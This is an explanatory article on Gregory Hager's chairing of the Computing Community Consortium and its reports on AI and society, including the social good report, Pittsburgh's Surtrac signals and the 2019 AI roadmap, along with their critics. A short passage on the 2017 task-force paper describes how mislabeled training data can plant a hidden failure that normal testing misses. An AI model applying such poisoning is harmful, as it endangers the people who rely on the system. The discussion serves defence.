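# Gregory Hager, the Computing Community Consortium and its work on AI and society

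## Gregory Hager and the Computing Community Consortium

Gregory Hager is a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who works on robots, computer vision and the medical uses of AI. From July 2014 to June 2016 he chaired the council of the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), the committee through which computing researchers in the United States decide what they want to study next and argue for it to federal agencies that might fund it. He then co-chaired the CCC's task force on artificial intelligence, which ran until 2018. Most of the CCC's publications on AI and society came out around or after the end of his time as chair, so separating his work from other people's requires attention to dates.

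### How the CCC works

The CCC grew out of concern about computer science's funding and standing. In the mid-2000s, officials at the National Science Foundation (NSF) and leading researchers feared that policymakers had come to see the field as "yesterday's news", according to the CCC's *Introduction to the CCC and the CCC Council* (2017), a set of slides for new members. Fewer students wanted to study computer science, and the field had no shared research goals likely to interest people outside it. In March 2006 NSF invited proposals for a body to develop such goals. The Computing Research Association (CRA), whose members are university departments, companies and government laboratories, responded in October with letters of support from 132 doctoral programs and 16 corporations, and the CCC started late that year as a CRA committee, according to the CCC's *About the CCC*.

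NSF has funded the consortium ever since. One award of about $8.4 million ran from October 2012 to September 2019, covering all of Hager's term (listed in the grants database Grantome). In August 2026 NSF renewed its support for another four years (Mackoul, 2026, *NSF Funds Four More Years of CCC Visioning*). The money comes through a cooperative agreement, a type of award in which, unlike with a grant, the agency stays involved in the work.

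That involvement limits what a chair can do. Under NSF's *General Programmatic Terms and Conditions for the Computing Community Consortium (CCC)*, the chair and vice chair direct all the CCC's activities, lead a council of about 20 researchers and deal with federal policymakers. They also write a strategic plan with a small executive committee and update it every year. But NSF approves the plan, and both NSF and the CRA must approve each new chair, vice chair and council member. Nobody may spend the award on lobbying, which includes any attempt to influence legislation. The chair doesn't award research grants either. The CCC's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes choosing what to fund as "the privilege and responsibility of each funding agency". The arrangement is still a little circular, because NSF pays the CCC, vets its officers, holds a call with them every two weeks and is the first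 audience for the research agendas they produce.

The CCC's main tool is the visioning workshop, a meeting at which researchers agree on the open questions in some field and write them up for funders. An agency, the council, or any researcher who answers an open call can suggest one. The council reviews proposals at least four times a year and often works with the proposers on a second or third version. White papers are shorter and need no workshop. A few invited experts or council members write each one to argue for a line of research. The CCC also has task forces of council members and some outsiders. Each follows one subject, such as healthcare or privacy, and can produce white papers or call a workshop on it. The council revises the list of subjects every year.

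The CCC often cites robotics as an example of its influence. Researchers held four meetings in the summer of 2008 and published a roadmap in May 2009. A year later the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which also ran the federal inquiry into AI in 2016, told agencies to include robotics in their budgets for fiscal year 2012. The National Robotics Initiative followed in the summer of 2011. This is the CCC's own account, and the order of events doesn't show whether the agencies would have funded robotics anyway. The funding program came three years after the first meeting, which is longer than a CCC chair's two-year term.

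The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD) coordinates computing research across federal agencies, and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviews that program for the president every few years. By the CCC's count, members of its council, whose job was to promote computing research, made up a third of the contributors to the 2015 review. Hager, then the CCC's chair, led that review with Susan Graham, the previous chair, according to NSF.

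### Hager's roles and their dates

Hager earned a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 1988, joined the Yale faculty in 1990 and moved to Johns Hopkins in 1999. He holds 39 patents and helped found four companies. Much of his research concerns robots that use cameras to guide their movements. In medicine, he is best known for the "language of surgery", a way of studying how surgeons operate by analyzing video of operations and recordings of the surgeons' movements. The CCC papers he signed as chair are on related subjects, robots and hospitals.

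Hager became vice chair in July 2013 (Steed, 2013, *Computing Community Consortium Announces New Council Members and Executive Committee*) and chair on July 1, 2014, under new bylaws that made the vice chair the expected successor. His statement on taking over, in the Computing Research Association's *New Leadership at CCC* (2014), listed four themes: computing in the physical world, computing in social life, brain research, and the growing share of new PhDs who leave for industry. AI and society was not among them, and the statement mentioned AI by name only once, in the passage on brain research.

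Elizabeth Mynatt of Georgia Tech succeeded him on July 1, 2016, and Hager became past chair. The AI task force dates from the same year. In early 2017, Hager led it with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) (Hager, 2017, *CCC White Paper*). The roster later changed, and the Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force* lists Hager and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University as chairs and Horvitz as a member. The group's stated job was to describe what AI could and could not yet do, help draw up research agendas, and understand AI's potential for "tremendous social good", with no matching line about harm.

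In its own white paper, from early 2017, the task force argued to other computer scientists that AI would need faster hardware, better programming tools and defenses against attackers who feed a system misleading data, and that it would give researchers in those areas new problems to work on. The task force also recommended formal methods, mathematical techniques for checking that a program meets its specification, as a way to keep AI systems within the goals and limits people set for them.

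During Hager's term as chair, the CCC produced a series of white papers on autonomous robots in June 2015 and the report *Next Generation Robotics* (2016). It also held a workshop on AI for social good three weeks before he stepped down, though the workshop's report did not appear until March 2017. The CCC's response to OSTP's 2016 request for information on AI belongs to the period after his term, at least as the CCC presented it, since *The Future of AI* (Wright, 2016), published that September, credits him as past chair. Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman led the CCC's 20-year research roadmap in 2018 and 2019, and Hager is not on the steering committee listed on the title page of their report, *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*. He took charge of NSF's computing directorate in June 2024.

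Outside the CCC, Hager sat on the first study panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) lists him among its 17 authors. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) explains that Horvitz conceived the study, that Stanford University hosts it, and that a new panel is meant to assess the state of AI and its effects on people and society about every five years for at least a century. The first panel looked at eight areas of life in North American cities, including transportation, healthcare and employment, and the newest report came out in November 2026 (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

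### What the CCC produced under Hager

The CCC counted 18 white papers and 13 visioning workshops for the term. Wright (2016) gave those figures in *CCC Announces New Leadership* on May 2, two months before the handover, so they leave out the social good workshop.

Few of these dealt with AI's effects on society. The CCC's slides name workshops from 2014 to early 2016 on brain science, aging at home, access for people with disabilities, privacy and robotics. The privacy workshop addressed a social question, but it was about building privacy into computer systems in general. Wright (2016), in *CCC Led White Papers*, lists three white papers for the first weeks of 2016, on computing tools for science, research on computing education, and connected devices in cities. The main exception is the 2015 series on autonomous robots, *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*.

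According to *CCC-led White Papers on the Science of Autonomy* (Wright, 2015), the CCC commissioned the series in May 2015 and announced it on June 25. The CCC refers to eight papers, but the announcement lists eight subjects, from construction to defense, plus a general overview. The haste shows in places, such as the figures for manufacturing's share of the American economy, which is 7 percent in the overview and about 12 percent in the transportation paper.

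*Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, an overview by Hager, Rus and colleagues (2015), starts by distinguishing automation from autonomy. An automated machine, such as an elevator, follows rules that engineers fixed in advance, and they can test it against all the inputs they expect, or at least a representative sample. An autonomous machine gets a goal and a set of limits, and has to find its own way to the goal in situations nobody wrote a rule for. A self-driving car, for example, is told where to go and must obey traffic law on the way. The testing that certifies an elevator as safe will not be enough for the car. Hager and colleagues therefore also require an autonomous system to detect when its goal conflicts with its rules, and then to "fail" gracefully.

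Arkin and Sukhatme (2016), in the series' defense paper, point out that autonomy has no agreed definition, and that in the simplest sense it means a machine doing a task without human input. A thermostat is autonomous in that sense, but Hager and colleagues use it as an example of automation.

They describe a world 20 years ahead, about 2035. Most transportation is autonomous and far safer, people supervise mining and disaster response from a distance, healthcare and manufacturing produce twice as much per hour of work, and old people have round-the-clock help from machines at home. They stress that the technology of 2015 could not do this. They also concede that autonomy has as much potential to disrupt as to help, that some kinds of jobs would change permanently, and that society would need new legal and ethical rules. But they discuss these concerns only briefly and don't address them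 in their examples. Under law enforcement, they look forward to surveillance cameras that track criminals better but don't mention the other people the cameras would track.

The overview calls for research on five groups of questions. Four are mainly technical: how much a machine should learn and how much its makers should build in, how to combine many parts without making the whole less reliable, how to sense the world well enough to act in it, and how people and machines can make their intentions clear to each other. The fifth asks about the policy, legal, ethical and economic consequences, and how to frame those issues so that the answers don't go out of date as machines change. That last question is a good one, but the overview doesn't answer it. It concludes that the human and economic losses from failing to explore automation would, in most cases, far outweigh the risks of going ahead.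 It supports the case for benefits with figures, such as more than 30,000 road deaths a year in the United States, but doesn't estimate the risks, so the comparison rests on judgment.

In the healthcare paper, Hager and Horvitz (2015) describe an imaginary patient with a bad gallbladder. A mobile robot meets the patient at reception, takes some measurements, arranges the tests and a specialist, and provides company all day. Machines prepare the patient for surgery, supervised by a nurse who now has time to talk, and a single surgeon runs the operating room. Machines would take over the repetitive work so that staff could attend to people. Hager and Horvitz also want to record the operations that surgeons already perform with robots, more than half a million a year at the time, and use the recordings to build a store of best practice that could be used to coach surgeons as they work.

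Hager and Horvitz's most concrete proposal, which they offer as a challenge to the field, is a machine for home care that would clear the airways of patients too weak to cough. They cite a 2002 poll in which over 85 percent of Americans believed that dying people would most like to receive care at home, while over 70 percent of deaths happened in professional facilities. One obstacle to home care is that some patients need somebody to clear their airways day and night. The machine would have to listen for trouble with breathing, understand a nod or an eye movement, and do the suctioning gently. For this and their other proposals, they ask for research on moving through crowded and changing places, working with people of very different abilities, handling small, soft or fragile things, and developing software that can follow a surgical procedure as it unfolds. They also want realistic "living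 labs" for testing. They count safety and privacy among the obstacles, but their research list doesn't cover who is responsible for a machine's mistake or what happens to the aides whose work it takes over.

In the transportation paper, Lee and Pokutta (2015) discuss social effects in more depth and with more confidence. They repeat forecasts that about 75 percent of vehicles will be autonomous by 2040 and that shared, electric, self-driving vehicles could save $1 trillion a year. They expect fewer crashes, since human error causes most of them, and more freedom for children, the elderly and people with disabilities. They welcome the idea that self-driving cars will let cities sprawl again and also expect large fuel savings, but they don't ask whether longer trips would reduce those savings. They devote only one substantive sentence to jobs, saying that autonomous transportation may replace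 several kinds of work and may also create better jobs, for instance in running the fleets.

They are more careful about what remains to be done. Laser sensors cost more than the car they sat on and worked poorly in snow and rain, and a car that relied on a prepared map could fail when a road was closed. They ask for protection against hacking and the release of people's driving histories, and for methods to test and certify an autonomous vehicle before the public has to trust it. They also want rules on liability and use, which lawmakers should develop "in close dialog" with experts in the technology, but they do not ask for a study of the drivers who would lose their work.

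A year later, in the last month of Hager's term, *Next Generation Robotics* repeated several of the overview's research questions. The question about the policy implications of autonomy appeared word for word and was still unanswered.

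## The case for aiming AI research at public needs, and its critics

The CCC took up AI and society at a workshop in Washington on June 7, 2016, co-sponsored by OSTP and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It was one of five AI meetings that OSTP helped hold around the country. More than 300 people attended and another 3,500 watched online. Hager welcomed the attendees and moderated the panels on sustainability and public welfare, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good Speakers*. The Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence For Social Good* (2016) lists ten organizers, three of whom worked at OSTP. Two of those three also signed the workshop's report.

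### What Hager and colleagues argue

In *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2017), Hager, Drobnis and colleagues start from the idea that AI's benefits depend partly on which questions researchers choose to work on. AI had already changed retail, advertising, defense and manufacturing, they say, but had done little for education, public health or criminal justice. They define work for social good as work that improves life for a broad population, through education, safety, health or surroundings, in ways that "may not have direct economic impact or return". They don't state an economic reason for the gap, but their definition suggests that companies have little reason to pay for such work. Many conservation projects, for instance, depend on volunteers, private donors and grants, and Hager and his colleagues doubt that any of these will provide steady money. They call worries about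 AI's future safety legitimate, but don't want them to crowd out benefits available now.

Hager and colleagues also want to change how researchers work. They argue that research should start from an actual use, because use raises problems that don't appear in a tidy dataset. For example, someone who studies social networks in a poor community, where few people have reliable phones, has to work with an incomplete map of who knows whom. Part of each team should come from the field being studied, such as medicine or ecology. A faster algorithm or a good simulation shouldn't count as success until somebody has measured the results in practice. Measuring them takes longer than the six-month cycle of AI conferences, and the leading conferences prefer new methods and leave applied work to less prestigious ones. Hager and colleagues therefore ask for new places to publish and new prizes, so that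 young researchers can build careers on applied work. Computer scientists could do much of this without waiting for a federal agency.

The report covers four areas, including cities, sustainability and health. For cities, it deals mostly with transportation, including traffic signals that adjust to traffic and fleets of small vehicles that take people to and from transit stops. One sustainability example is PAWS, a system for wildlife parks in Africa. It learns from past poaching records where poachers are likely to strike, then uses game theory to plan low-cost patrols to deter them. In health, a system called nEmesis finds Twitter users who have posted from a restaurant, checks whether they mention symptoms of food poisoning over the next 72 hours, and alerts inspectors if they do.

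As an example of AI for public welfare, Hager and colleagues describe a model that predicts which children in Chicago are at risk of lead poisoning. The city has about 200,000 buildings that predate the ban on lead paint, far more than it can inspect, and cities often act only after a blood test shows that a child has high lead levels. The model's predictions could let inspectors go first to the homes where a child is most likely to be harmed. Chicago's health department was running a trial of the model when the report came out.

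Hager and colleagues attach two conditions to this. People must be able to see how a system reaches its conclusions, since a "black box" trained on biased data may rely on racist, sexist or even illegal inferences. People should also keep authority over the system, at least where they have better control or knowledge than it does. Because this second condition bases human authority on human skill, it protects people less as machines improve, and it wouldn't help someone who simply objects to a machine deciding their case.

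Stephen Smith, Rayid Ghani and Suchi Saria, who co-wrote the report, each helped develop a system it uses as an example. Smith worked on the traffic signals, Ghani on the police officer model and Saria on the sepsis score.

### Traffic signals in Pittsburgh

Surtrac, a traffic-signal system developed at Carnegie Mellon University, puts a small computer at each intersection. The computer groups approaching cars into clusters, treats each cluster as a job to schedule, and looks for the order of green lights that causes the least total delay. It can revise this plan every second. It also sends neighboring intersections a forecast of the traffic heading their way, so that they can plan further ahead. Hager and colleagues report that Surtrac cut travel times by 25 percent, waiting by over 40 percent and emissions by 21 percent.

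Those figures come from a pilot that the developers ran at nine intersections in the East Liberty neighborhood. Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013), in *SURTRAC*, had drivers cover 12 busy routes 13 times under the old signals in March 2012 and 13 times under Surtrac in June, and tracked them with a phone app. The researchers calculated emissions from estimated fuel use rather than measuring exhaust. Comparing periods three months apart can't rule out other causes, especially when redevelopment was changing the neighborhood's traffic. Still, traffic was about 5 percent heavier in June, which should have made Surtrac's job harder. The old signals weren't especially bad either, since eight of the nine had rush-hour plans from early 2011 and responded to passing cars during the rest of the day.

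Eleven of the 12 routes improved at midday, but only eight did in each of the other periods. No route got worse in every period, and those that got worse in some were generally ones the old timing had favored, according to the US Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* (2013). A later test on a corridor of 23 Pittsburgh intersections compared traffic with Surtrac on and off, using data that Carnegie Mellon researchers helped collect. With Surtrac on, drivers stopped less often and westbound trips were faster in the morning and evening peaks, but midday speeds fell on one of the westbound roads.

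Neither test shows what happened to people outside cars. Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights*, from spring 2022, reported that pedestrians and cyclists had noticed longer waits at corners, because the system's cameras mostly monitored vehicles. Nick Ross, the city's chief traffic engineer, told the magazine that the first version was "very good at moving cars" but had flaws common to adaptive signals. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* describes an upgrade, already under way in April 2020 at the city's request, that was meant to give pedestrians significantly more time to cross.

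Hager and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Surtrac ran at 50 intersections and that Pittsburgh had the plans and money for 150 more. In late 2018 the city expected to add them within two years, and the mayor had set aside $11.3 million for 2019 (Bauder, 2018, *Pittsburgh expanding system of 'smart' traffic lights to ease congestion*). In spring 2022 Surtrac still ran at 50 intersections. That May, *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (Route Fifty, 2022) described the expansion as a plan. In October the first phase was still in design and the city had not yet bought the adaptive signal system, according to slides by Thompson-Graves (2022, *City of Pittsburgh*). *Smart Pittsburgh*, an undated page by the engineering firm VHB, still describes signal systems as part of the firm's design work.

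Surtrac did better as a business. Smith and a colleague founded Rapid Flow to sell it, and 22 cities were using it by 2022. That October, another traffic technology company, Miovision, announced that it had bought Rapid Flow, according to Gowling WLG's *Miovision acquires Rapid Flow Technologies*. So the report's most fully documented success is a commercial one. The public part of the plan stalled for years after the research had produced a working system, and better research questions would not have prevented the delay.

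### Two errors in the transportation chapter

In the same chapter, Hager and colleagues write that traffic congestion, which they discuss in terms of American cities, adds 50 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere every year. They cite no source, and the figure can't be right, because the whole world emits less than that. A more likely figure is about 25 billion kilograms, which Best Practice AI's *Surtrac reduces intersection wait times by 40% and travel time by 25%* quotes from *IEEE Spectrum*. That is 25 million metric tons, and the chapter's figure is nearly 2,000 times as large. In pounds, the more likely figure is about 55 billion, so somebody may have written "tons" instead of "pounds".

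The other error is one of judgment. Hager and colleagues say that cities can now test transportation changes and learn from them before regulators adopt a policy. They see a need "to lower the standards for testing novel AI technologies" and transportation models, which may first require dealing with the public's "psychological concerns". On a generous reading, they only want to make small trials easier to start, but they don't say which standards they mean, or separate the rules for starting a trial from the evidence a city should demand before expanding one. They also treat public worry as an obstacle to research, when it might help identify what could go wrong.

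Surtrac is a poor argument for lower standards. Pittsburgh's existing signal controllers kept enforcing safety constraints while the city piloted the new software. A stricter test that also timed pedestrians might have caught their longer waits before the system spread to 50 intersections. The advice also conflicts with the report's own chapter on sustainability, which calls for "precautionary monitoring". Under this approach, researchers who introduce a new policy would track many things they don't expect to change, such as pedestrian waiting times, to catch side effects.

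### Police officers and patients

The University of Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy built the police model as part of a White House initiative on police data. Police departments already had "early intervention" systems to flag officers who might get into trouble. The new model uses training, payroll, dispatch records, complaints, internal investigations and other data to give each officer a risk score. Compared with the existing system, it correctly identified 10 to 20 percent more of the officers who went on to have an adverse incident within 12 months, and produced 50 to 60 percent fewer false positives.

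Suppose the old system had correctly flagged 100 officers and wrongly flagged 200. The new one would correctly flag 110 to 120 and wrongly flag 80 to 100. That's an improvement, especially for the officers no longer wrongly flagged. These figures measure only how well the systems predict. Hager and colleagues say that early help for officers "can lead to" fewer injuries and better relations with the public, but they give no results from a department that tried this. They also don't say what share of all the officers who later had incidents either system flagged.

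The model also learns largely from a police department's own records. If residents don't file complaints, or supervisors don't write them up, an officer can look safer than they are. The inputs include officer demographics, even though the same report later warns about racist and sexist inferences. Hager and colleagues don't say how the model uses the demographics, or whether an officer can see the score and challenge it.

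Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and according to the report, 750,000 Americans a year develop a severe form of it. Saria's team built a score that combines data already in a patient's electronic record to identify those at risk earlier than usual care does. The argument for the score is that earlier warnings lead doctors to treat patients sooner, and that fewer patients then die. The report gives figures only for the last step, the effect of earlier treatment on deaths. Each hour of delay is associated with a 7 to 8 percent rise in mortality, according to a 2006 study of antibiotics in septic shock, and prompt treatment cuts deaths by more than half, according to an article from the Dartmouth-Hitchcock medical center about its own work. The report doesn't show how often the score is right, how many false alarms it raises or whether patients did better in hospitals that used it.

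Hager and colleagues write only that early warning "opens up the possibility" of timely treatment. The CCC was less cautious just after the workshop. Wright (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, listed among things "actually happening in the world today" diagnosing a patient 25 hours before septic shock and sending the right police officer to calm a situation. In their report, Hager and colleagues present choosing whom to send to an emergency call as a question for researchers.

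The health chapter also explains how a score like this could go wrong. Medical records reflect what doctors chose to measure and what insurers paid for, as well as how sick the patient was. A model can pick up on those habits, for example by treating a doctor's order for a test as a sign of illness, and then do harm when the habits change. Hager and colleagues therefore want researchers to test health models in working hospitals, where conditions keep shifting, as well as on fixed sets of old records.

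Surtrac partly meets the report's standard of measured results in the field, but the other two had not yet been shown to help anyone.

### Good for whom?

Critics mostly object to the word "good", and better trials would not answer that objection. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher then at Santa Clara University, raised the problem six weeks after the workshop in *On Artificial Intelligence and the Public Good*, a reply to the same OSTP request for information that the CCC answered. Vallor called it "striking and concerning" that the request didn't mention the ethics of AI research, and said that vague references to the public good were no substitute. Vallor also listed six urgent problems. Hager and colleagues take up two of them, human oversight and hidden bias. They barely touch the others, which include the effect of automation on jobs and inequality, the loss of human skills, and people's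 habit of trusting machines too much. That habit matters for any system that advises a nurse or a police supervisor, because keeping a person in charge helps little if the person just accepts the advice. Vallor asked OSTP to fund research on AI ethics and on how ethicists and engineers can work together.

Ben Green, then a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Harvard, made a broader criticism in his 2019 paper *"Good" isn't good enough*. He argued that computer scientists rely on vague ideas of which parts of society are good or bad, and rarely consider what kind of social change their projects bring about. He compared their approach to a greedy algorithm, which takes whatever step looks best at the moment and never checks where the steps lead. Surtrac's designers made its signals coordinate to avoid this problem, because a signal that responds only to its own traffic can make choices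 that seem good locally but are bad for the network. In Green's view, computer science has no such check on its social projects, and keeps choosing small technical reforms because it knows how to make them.

The police model, for example, may help a department find officers who need training or rest, but it doesn't change the department's rules on force, how often it sends armed officers to calls, or who investigates complaints. It could even make reform less likely if a city points to the software as proof that it has acted. LPE Project's *Algorithmic Imaginaries* borrows the social theorist André Gorz's distinction between "reformist" reforms, which work within an existing system, and "non-reformist" ones, which open the way to changing it. A risk score that only supervisors see is reformist. Publishing the department-wide pattern, so that residents could press for new rules, would be closer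 to a non-reformist reform. A strong argument for the model is that a resident who avoids a beating this year has gained something, whatever happens to the institution. But that argument depends on evidence that the model prevents beatings, which the report doesn't have.

VentureBeat's *No, AI is not for social good* (2019) makes the point about definitions more bluntly, arguing that working on energy, health or criminal justice does not by itself make a project good. Its example is a center at the University of Southern California whose projects included predicting whether crimes in Los Angeles were related to gangs. The CCC used the term "AI for social good" loosely enough to invite this criticism. According to the Computing Community Consortium's *AAAI Symposium on AI for Social Good* (2017), the call for a follow-up meeting in March 2017, which Hager helped organize, covered "almost any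 real-world problem" that is important for society's benefit and that AI might solve. Its examples ranged from monitoring old people for depression to planning patrols at airports.

Hager and colleagues anticipated some of these criticisms. They write that many public welfare problems have no clear end point and that effects may take decades to appear, so projects need long-term plans if they are to be more than "feel-good" stories. They say most problems are local, and that a city's response to lead poisoning will depend on what its government can do and what residents will accept. They also call for deep and sustained contact between researchers and the communities they want to help. The criticism that the field thinks only about technology does not fairly describe these passages.

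But Hager and colleagues don't describe any way for a community to choose the problem or turn a project down. They recommend designing systems around their users because this is "essential for adoption", and they want researchers to meet local communities to educate the public about AI. The report's list of participants in the discussion after the workshop includes people from universities, federal agencies, companies and professional bodies, and a local government innovation officer, but no patients' group, civil rights organization or neighborhood association.

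In the boldest proposals of the public welfare chapter, Hager and colleagues suggest combining public data with "the growing body of surveillance data" to find people in danger of becoming homeless or going to prison. They would also use social media and school records to find groups of students who are falling behind. Someone flagged this way might get help or more attention from the police, depending on who holds the list. Hager and colleagues ask for privacy protections and ways to weigh ethical harms and benefits, but they leave open who would do the weighing and whether a person could stay off the list.

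### Kalil's challenges

Tom Kalil, a former deputy director of OSTP, offered a more concrete way to choose goals in a paper the CCC posted on its website in 2017. Hager contributed to the post that introduced it, Wright (2017), in *AI for Good*. Kalil proposes a six-part strategy of supporting research, enlarging the workforce, addressing risks such as unsafe or unfair systems, planning for several possible futures, involving the public, and finding ways to spread AI's benefits. The government and its partners would drive the strategy by setting challenges. For each challenge, they would have to say how they will measure success, what actions could make it achievable, and who could carry them out.

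Some of the sample challenges have definite targets:

- raise the pay of workers without a college education by $10,000 in six months or less, by teaching them a skill that leads to a middle-class job
- cut errors in medical diagnosis by 80 percent
- let old people live independently for at least five more years, in "smart" homes
- increase the capacity of American roads by 50 percent while reducing accidents and injuries

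Others are less precise, such as toys that prepare children from poor families for school. Kalil also says that market forces will be enough for many uses of AI, and would reserve public and charitable effort for the rest. Hager and colleagues never make this distinction as clearly, though doing so would have helped them with a case like Surtrac.

A target makes clear what people are arguing about, but it can still be the wrong target, as the one for roads shows. Popular Science cites a 2011 study in which the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found that people drove more when cities added road capacity. A program could therefore meet Kalil's 50 percent target and leave drivers in the same traffic jams, with more cars on the road. People who walk or take the bus might have picked a different goal, and Kalil's three questions cover who can help reach a goal but not who should set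 it.

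## Which research should come first, present uses or long-term safety

In the social good report, Hager and colleagues accepted long-term worries about AI as legitimate but warned against letting them obscure AI's near-term benefits. They thought there was already a "significant spotlight" on those worries, but gave no figures on how much money or attention went to work on long-term safety or on present uses.

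Other researchers were more afraid of starting too late. Safety research might take many years, and very capable systems could arrive before anyone had finished it.

Hager's own work doesn't clearly favor either side. A month before the social good report, his task force published a white paper that treats safety as work for most areas of computer science.

### What AI needs from the rest of computing

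Hager, Bryant and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Require Progress Across all of Computer Science*, argue that safe and useful AI depends on progress in six other areas: hardware, the theory of algorithms, cybersecurity, formal methods, programming languages and human-computer interaction. Speed, for example, may not matter when a search engine takes 0.4 seconds to answer instead of 0.2, but a car going 60 miles an hour travels almost 18 feet in that extra 0.2 seconds.

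Their section on cybersecurity deals with corrupted training data. A learning system builds its model from examples, so an attacker who can change the examples can change the model without touching the code. Somebody who mislabeled enough pictures of stop signs, for instance, could cause a self-driving car to drive through stop signs. Hager and colleagues warn that such tampering may be hard to detect, because engineers had few ways to test a learned model. Engineers usually test a model on new examples, and a model that fails only in cases the attacker chose can pass that test.

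An attacker can also target a system once it is in use, without tampering with its training data. Hager and colleagues imagine an autonomous armored truck. Robbers would have a strong reason to look for a situation unlike anything in the truck's training, and they could stop it by creating one.

Testing has a similar weakness with accidents, since it covers only the cases somebody thought to try. Formal verification covers every case by proving that a system always meets its specification. Intel developed such tools after losing $475 million on an early Pentium processor that, in very rare cases, divided numbers incorrectly. A division circuit suits the method well because its inputs are pairs of numbers and arithmetic defines the right answer for every pair.

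A car that has learned to drive is much harder to verify. Nobody can list every situation it will meet or define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. The car's behavior also depends on its training data. Hager and colleagues point out that the real "program" in a neural network is a set of numerical weights produced by training, so there are no human-written steps to check one by one. They therefore suggest the smaller goal of proving that a system stays within certain bounds. For example, a proof might show that the car never exceeds a set speed, but not that it will notice a child in the road. They also propose new ways to monitor a system while it runs.

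Even a complete proof shows only that a system meets its specification, and people can write the wrong specification. Hager and colleagues come closest to this problem when they discuss human-computer interaction. They ask for tools that help people spell out the values and preferences an automated system assumes and understand what those choices imply. They also want systems that can explain their results and handle ambiguous requests through conversation. But they don't say how to turn a value into something a machine can follow. People who worry about more capable systems see this as much of the problem, because a powerful machine with a badly stated goal could do harm without any attacker or malfunction.

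### The 2019 roadmap

The CCC's next major statement on AI, the 20-year roadmap, was much larger. Yolanda Gil, the president of AAAI, and Bart Selman, its president-elect, held three workshops between November 2018 and January 2019. Ninety-one researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial organizations took part. Hager is not listed among the participants, contributors or advisers, but several of his former co-authors are. Horvitz was an adviser, and the steering committee included Maja Matarić, who had co-written the white paper, and David Parkes and Ann Drobnis, who had signed the social good report.

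Gil and Selman start from six areas where they expect AI to help society: health, education, business, science, social policy and defense. They illustrate these with short stories set about 20 years ahead. In one, a city evacuates 10 million people before a hurricane while a hostile state attacks its computers. When the planning system detects conditions it can't handle, it falls back on other systems or gives control to people.

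Each workshop covered one area of research. Integrated intelligence means combining separate abilities, such as language and reasoning, in one system and adapting it to a particular person or organization. Meaningful interaction covers how people and machines work together, including machines that can explain their decisions and respond to emotions. Self-aware learning refers to systems that can assess the limits of what they have learned and tell their users when to trust them, not to systems that are conscious.

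The most expensive recommendations are for research centers shared by several universities, and for laboratories built around a practical mission, such as a hospital or school designed for AI experiments. Each center would get about $100 million a year for at least a decade and support roughly 100 faculty members, 200 engineers and 500 students. Each laboratory would get about the same amount a year for several decades. Gil and Selman also want open datasets and software, because companies keep many of the best ones to themselves. They recommend research competitions and training for AI workers at every level, and insist that none of the money should come from existing research programs.

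They criticize the rush to put AI products on the market before anyone had worked out principles for designing them safely. They want safety research to be part of building AI instead of an inspection afterwards, and they ask researchers to identify settings where AI might do more harm than good. They encourage students to train in "AI safety engineering". They also say that developers should be accountable for what their systems do, and that review boards should oversee research in companies as well as universities.

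Much of the technical work on trust concerns systems that fail when conditions change. A model trained at a university hospital, for example, may do badly at a veterans' hospital with different patients. Gil and Selman describe several defenses. Engineers could build in a margin of safety, as they do for bridges. A system could monitor incoming data for changes and adapt. Its output could also include an estimate of uncertainty, although in 2019 researchers had essentially no methods for measuring it once conditions had shifted.

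Under the timetable for user control, users should be able to correct a misbehaving system within 5 years, and within 10 years systems should convey their uncertainty and let users step in. Systems would tell users about significant changes in their own behavior only after 15 years, in 2034. But Gil and Selman warn that a system may not work the same way after an update, so users need that notice from the start.

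They also predict that even after 20 years of this research, AI systems will be "far from having general intelligent capabilities". They give no argument for this prediction, though it affects how urgent the safety work looks.

### What government did with the roadmap

The clearest sign of the roadmap's influence is the National AI Research Institutes, a program that NSF opened to applicants in 2019. The call for proposals cited the roadmap, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2020). When NSF announced its new institutes in August 2020, Wright (2020) noted in *NSF Advances Artificial Intelligence Research with New Nationwide Institutes* that the roadmap had recommended national research centers.

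The government's version was far smaller. The Computing Community Consortium reported that NSF and its partners expected to award about $120 million for up to six institutes and eight planning grants. One center of the kind Gil and Selman wanted would spend that in a little over 14 months. The consortium called the institutes "considerably less ambitious" than the roadmap's centers, but hoped they could be a "down-payment". Congress gave the institutes a basis in law with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The citation shows that NSF staff knew the roadmap, but not that it changed what they did.

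The National Science and Technology Council's federal research plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), came out in June, so it could not have cited the finished roadmap, which followed in August. Officials could have read the drafts that the CCC posted in March and May. They had also received separate comments from the CCC, which the consortium lists among the responses that informed the plan. The draft summary by Gil and Selman also reached the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained the summary among the commission's files under freedom of information law.

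### The case for starting early

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for more research to make increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial. Horvitz and Selman signed it, as did Thomas Dietterich, who later helped lead the roadmap's workshop on self-aware learning. The dispute was therefore partly a difference of emphasis among a fairly small group of researchers. OSTP addressed both subjects in 2016, holding a workshop on safety and control in Pittsburgh three weeks after the one on social good.

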